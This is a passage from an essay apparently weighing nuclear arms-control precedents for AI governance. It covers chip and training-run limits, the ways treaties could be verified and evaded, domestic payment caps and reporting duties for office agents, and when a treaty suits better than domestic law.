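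A limit on chips also needs a list of the chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, concentrates on specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors for later research. If a treaty covered only specialised chips, a developer might try to train on the others. The ban on poison gas that states agreed to before the First World War had a similar gap, because it covered only gas released from projectiles. At Ypres the German army released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable.

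Software makes reversible changes much harder to control. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a country could update a weapon's software after inspectors leave. They suggest monitoring the software continuously, or building the permitted function into hardware so that an update can't change it. Continuous monitoring is also risky, because a routine update just before a conflict could look like a violation.

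A rule based on tool access is harder to evade this way if the bank controls the limit and the company can't raise it alone. Domestic law could then slow changes down by requiring the bank to notify the regulator and wait three days before raising an agent's limit. START similarly made it slow to put removed warheads back on a missile. A three-day wait would annoy companies with urgent bills, but it would be less of a burden than having their software watched around the clock.

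### Whether the premises of arms control hold

Counting worked for nuclear missiles because they were distinct objects, slow to build and alter, visible to satellites, and owned by governments. Even some conventional weapons no longer fit this description. Dobell (2025), in *Bring back arms control*, reports the strategist Lawrence Freedman's view that weapons such as drones are becoming harder to count, and that AI is as much civilian as military.

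Among the things an AI rule could count, only large data centres take long to build, and even they are getting faster to build. A customer can start another thousand agents within hours. For data centres, Finke cites a fastest planned time of 12 months for a gigawatt-scale facility and about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far. Based on these figures, Finke recommends that members of an AI treaty give four months' notice before leaving. If a country outside the treaty got enough chips and started building, members would then be free of the limit in time to stay ahead of it.

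People disagree about how visible AI development is. Koonin argues that it leaves no unique footprint, and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, and leaves smaller ones to domestic oversight. Both can be right, because an outsider can find the building without knowing what the chips inside it are doing. Daley puts the visibility of training clusters somewhere between that of missile silos and that of biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

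A limit on chip ownership is much easier to verify than a limit on chip use. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors who want to check how many chips a country has need only its declaration and a search for undeclared clusters. To check how the chips are used, they must also confirm that the declared training runs happened as described, that the resulting models satisfy the rules, and that the known clusters did nothing else.

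The 1,000 agents in the example would go undetected under either kind of treaty. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. If each chip runs 20 agents, 1,000 agents need only 50 chips. Baker and colleagues think devices built into chips or attached to their network connections might also work on small deployments, but most of their other methods probably wouldn't.

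The assumption that governments own the dangerous items fails most plainly. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments keep under lock and key, with AI, where private industry has a much stronger role in deciding what is safe. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) goes further, describing the leading AI laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Private control makes a treaty harder to negotiate, because the negotiators don't control the technology directly. But it is mostly an advantage for domestic law, because a government can fine a company or send inspectors to its offices, which neither superpower could do to the other.

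### Sceptics and borrowers

The sceptics' arguments are strongest against international limits on developing AI. Koonin expects countries to abandon such limits when they become burdensome, and sees little hope of verifying them. But Koonin considers domestic rules on the use of AI feasible and notes that they already exist, so the paper gives no reason to doubt that a payment limit for the invoice-paying agent is feasible. Koonin also supports narrow international agreements, for example on AI systems that design biological weapons or attack the command of nuclear forces.

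McNamara is often closer to the other camp. In the briefing paper, McNamara warns that AI is far easier to replicate than a nuclear weapon, which weakens any attempt to stop its spread by making dangerous uses shameful. McNamara suggests that governments could track the chips used for training and license developers of particularly dangerous systems, so that each method catches some of what the other misses.

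Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control. They call it a "category error" to apply the logic of counting and capping to a general-purpose technology, and argue that none of the important inputs, such as computing time, weights and engineering talent, is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The first point is a good reason not to count models as though they were bombs. The second fits badly with their own proposal that the United States impose strict export controls on chips, cloud access and much else, because enforcing those controls would require tracking the chips. Their deeper objection is that China would cheat while the United States complied. If so, better counting rules wouldn't help, but this objection is about China rather than AI.

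*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, also concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to human-level AI. It proposes new arrangements instead, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

Lamberth and Scharre accept many of the same difficulties but are more hopeful, because countries that can't see the software can still limit something physical that goes with it. Countries worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not, much as several Cold War treaties restricted classes of missile instead of trying to determine which ones carried nuclear warheads. An office agent has no body, so the closest equivalent is probably its credential, which someone else issues and can check.

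CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) lists four conditions that make an agreement workable: a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, the ability to comply, the ability to verify, and a small number of parties. A ban on "dangerous agents" fails the first condition, while a limit of $5,000 on each payment easily meets the first three. The limit fails the fourth because thousands of companies would have to comply, but this matters less when one government regulates them all.

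In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure what made verification strong. During a two-day research sprint at Uppsala in April 2026, they scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors had and whether inspections were automatic. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Small differences mean little because the team chose how much each feature counted.

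Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, though there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties mainly to political symmetry, since both sides had the same reasons to demand inspections and the same ability to insist on them. For AI, they favour reporting duties and rules triggered by certain events, because they think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to introduce and justify.

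That seems sensible for treaties, but it matters less for domestic regulation, where a regulator can demand access by law and doesn't need symmetry with the company. The scores also measure how much checking a treaty contained, not whether it counted the right things. New START came second even though it counted every bomber as one warhead.

Hatz's review offers a reasonable way to settle part of this disagreement. It finds that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and shows what is unlikely to work. For instance, a legislature considering a compute threshold can take a warning from the history of MIRVs even if weights don't resemble warheads.

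### Several limits instead of one

New START's three limits overlapped, so a country could not meet one of them simply by shifting its forces into another category. Rules for agents could overlap in the same way. In the invoice example, three would cover most of the danger:

- The developer tests the model in several scaffolds, and a type rule applies to harms that need only text.
- The bank caps the total that all of a company's agents can pay in a day.
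- The company reports each new tool or credential before an agent uses it, and every serious error afterwards.

Suppose the 140 copies that can pay all belong to one company and could together lose $1.7 million a day, all through payments. If the bank caps the company's agents at $500,000 a day in total, the possible daily loss from all 1,000 copies falls from $3 million to $1.8 million. The cap still holds if the company starts another hundred agents, rewrites its scaffold or switches to a different model. It doesn't limit the $1.3 million that the read-only copies could lose, for instance by leaking confidential files, so the company needs the reporting duty as well.

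Overlapping rules help most when they don't all depend on the same evidence. If three checks each miss 30 percent of violations and fail independently, together they miss only 2.7 percent (0.3³). But if they all rely on the company's own logs, one false entry could cause all three to miss a violation, and the third check adds almost nothing to the first.

Baker and colleagues use the same principle for large-scale AI. They propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement:

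- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure properties such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They expect that a determined country could get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small group of loyal employees.

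Adding conditions to a rule doesn't always add protection. The revenue test in California's SB 53, for example, applies only to developers that already meet the compute test, so it can't cover any that the compute test misses. The nuclear limits, by contrast, each applied separately. Separate limits cost more to follow, and a ten-person company with one invoice-paying agent shouldn't need legal advice on each one. The bank's cap would probably be enough for such a company.

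#### Domestic law and treaties

Most limits on deployed agents belong in domestic law. The company and its bank are usually within the regulator's jurisdiction, so the regulator can demand records from both. Companies will lobby against changes, but a legislature can close a loophole without their consent, whereas the American SALT II negotiators needed Soviet agreement to define a heavy missile.

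Domestic law has less power over AI developers than over banks. Koonin points out that a laboratory that disliked its supervisor could move abroad, spread out its work or publish its weights. A bank can't escape supervision as easily, because it needs a charter and access to the central bank. One country's regulator also can't do much about foreign weights that anyone can download.

A treaty would make more sense for the largest training runs. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The treaty would aim to prevent surprises, not to stop development, which makes it less ambitious than a cap but easier to accept. National laws would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare these records with lists of chips.

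Even this limited bargain could fail because countries want to protect their secrets. Inspectors confirming the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can gather computing power and how its best laboratory organises its work. Daley worries that better AI tools for analysing the data would make this worse by revealing more secrets along with more violations, which would lead countries to share less. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that reports little beyond whether the country complied. The monitoring would also let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, but nobody has shown that this approach works against a hostile government.

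Any treaty limit would also need a way to change. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit on training compute. But a fixed limit would loosen every year as training became more efficient, so the organisation should also be able to lower it. The countries would have to agree to this power in advance, since the country with the most efficient training would have a strong reason to refuse it later.
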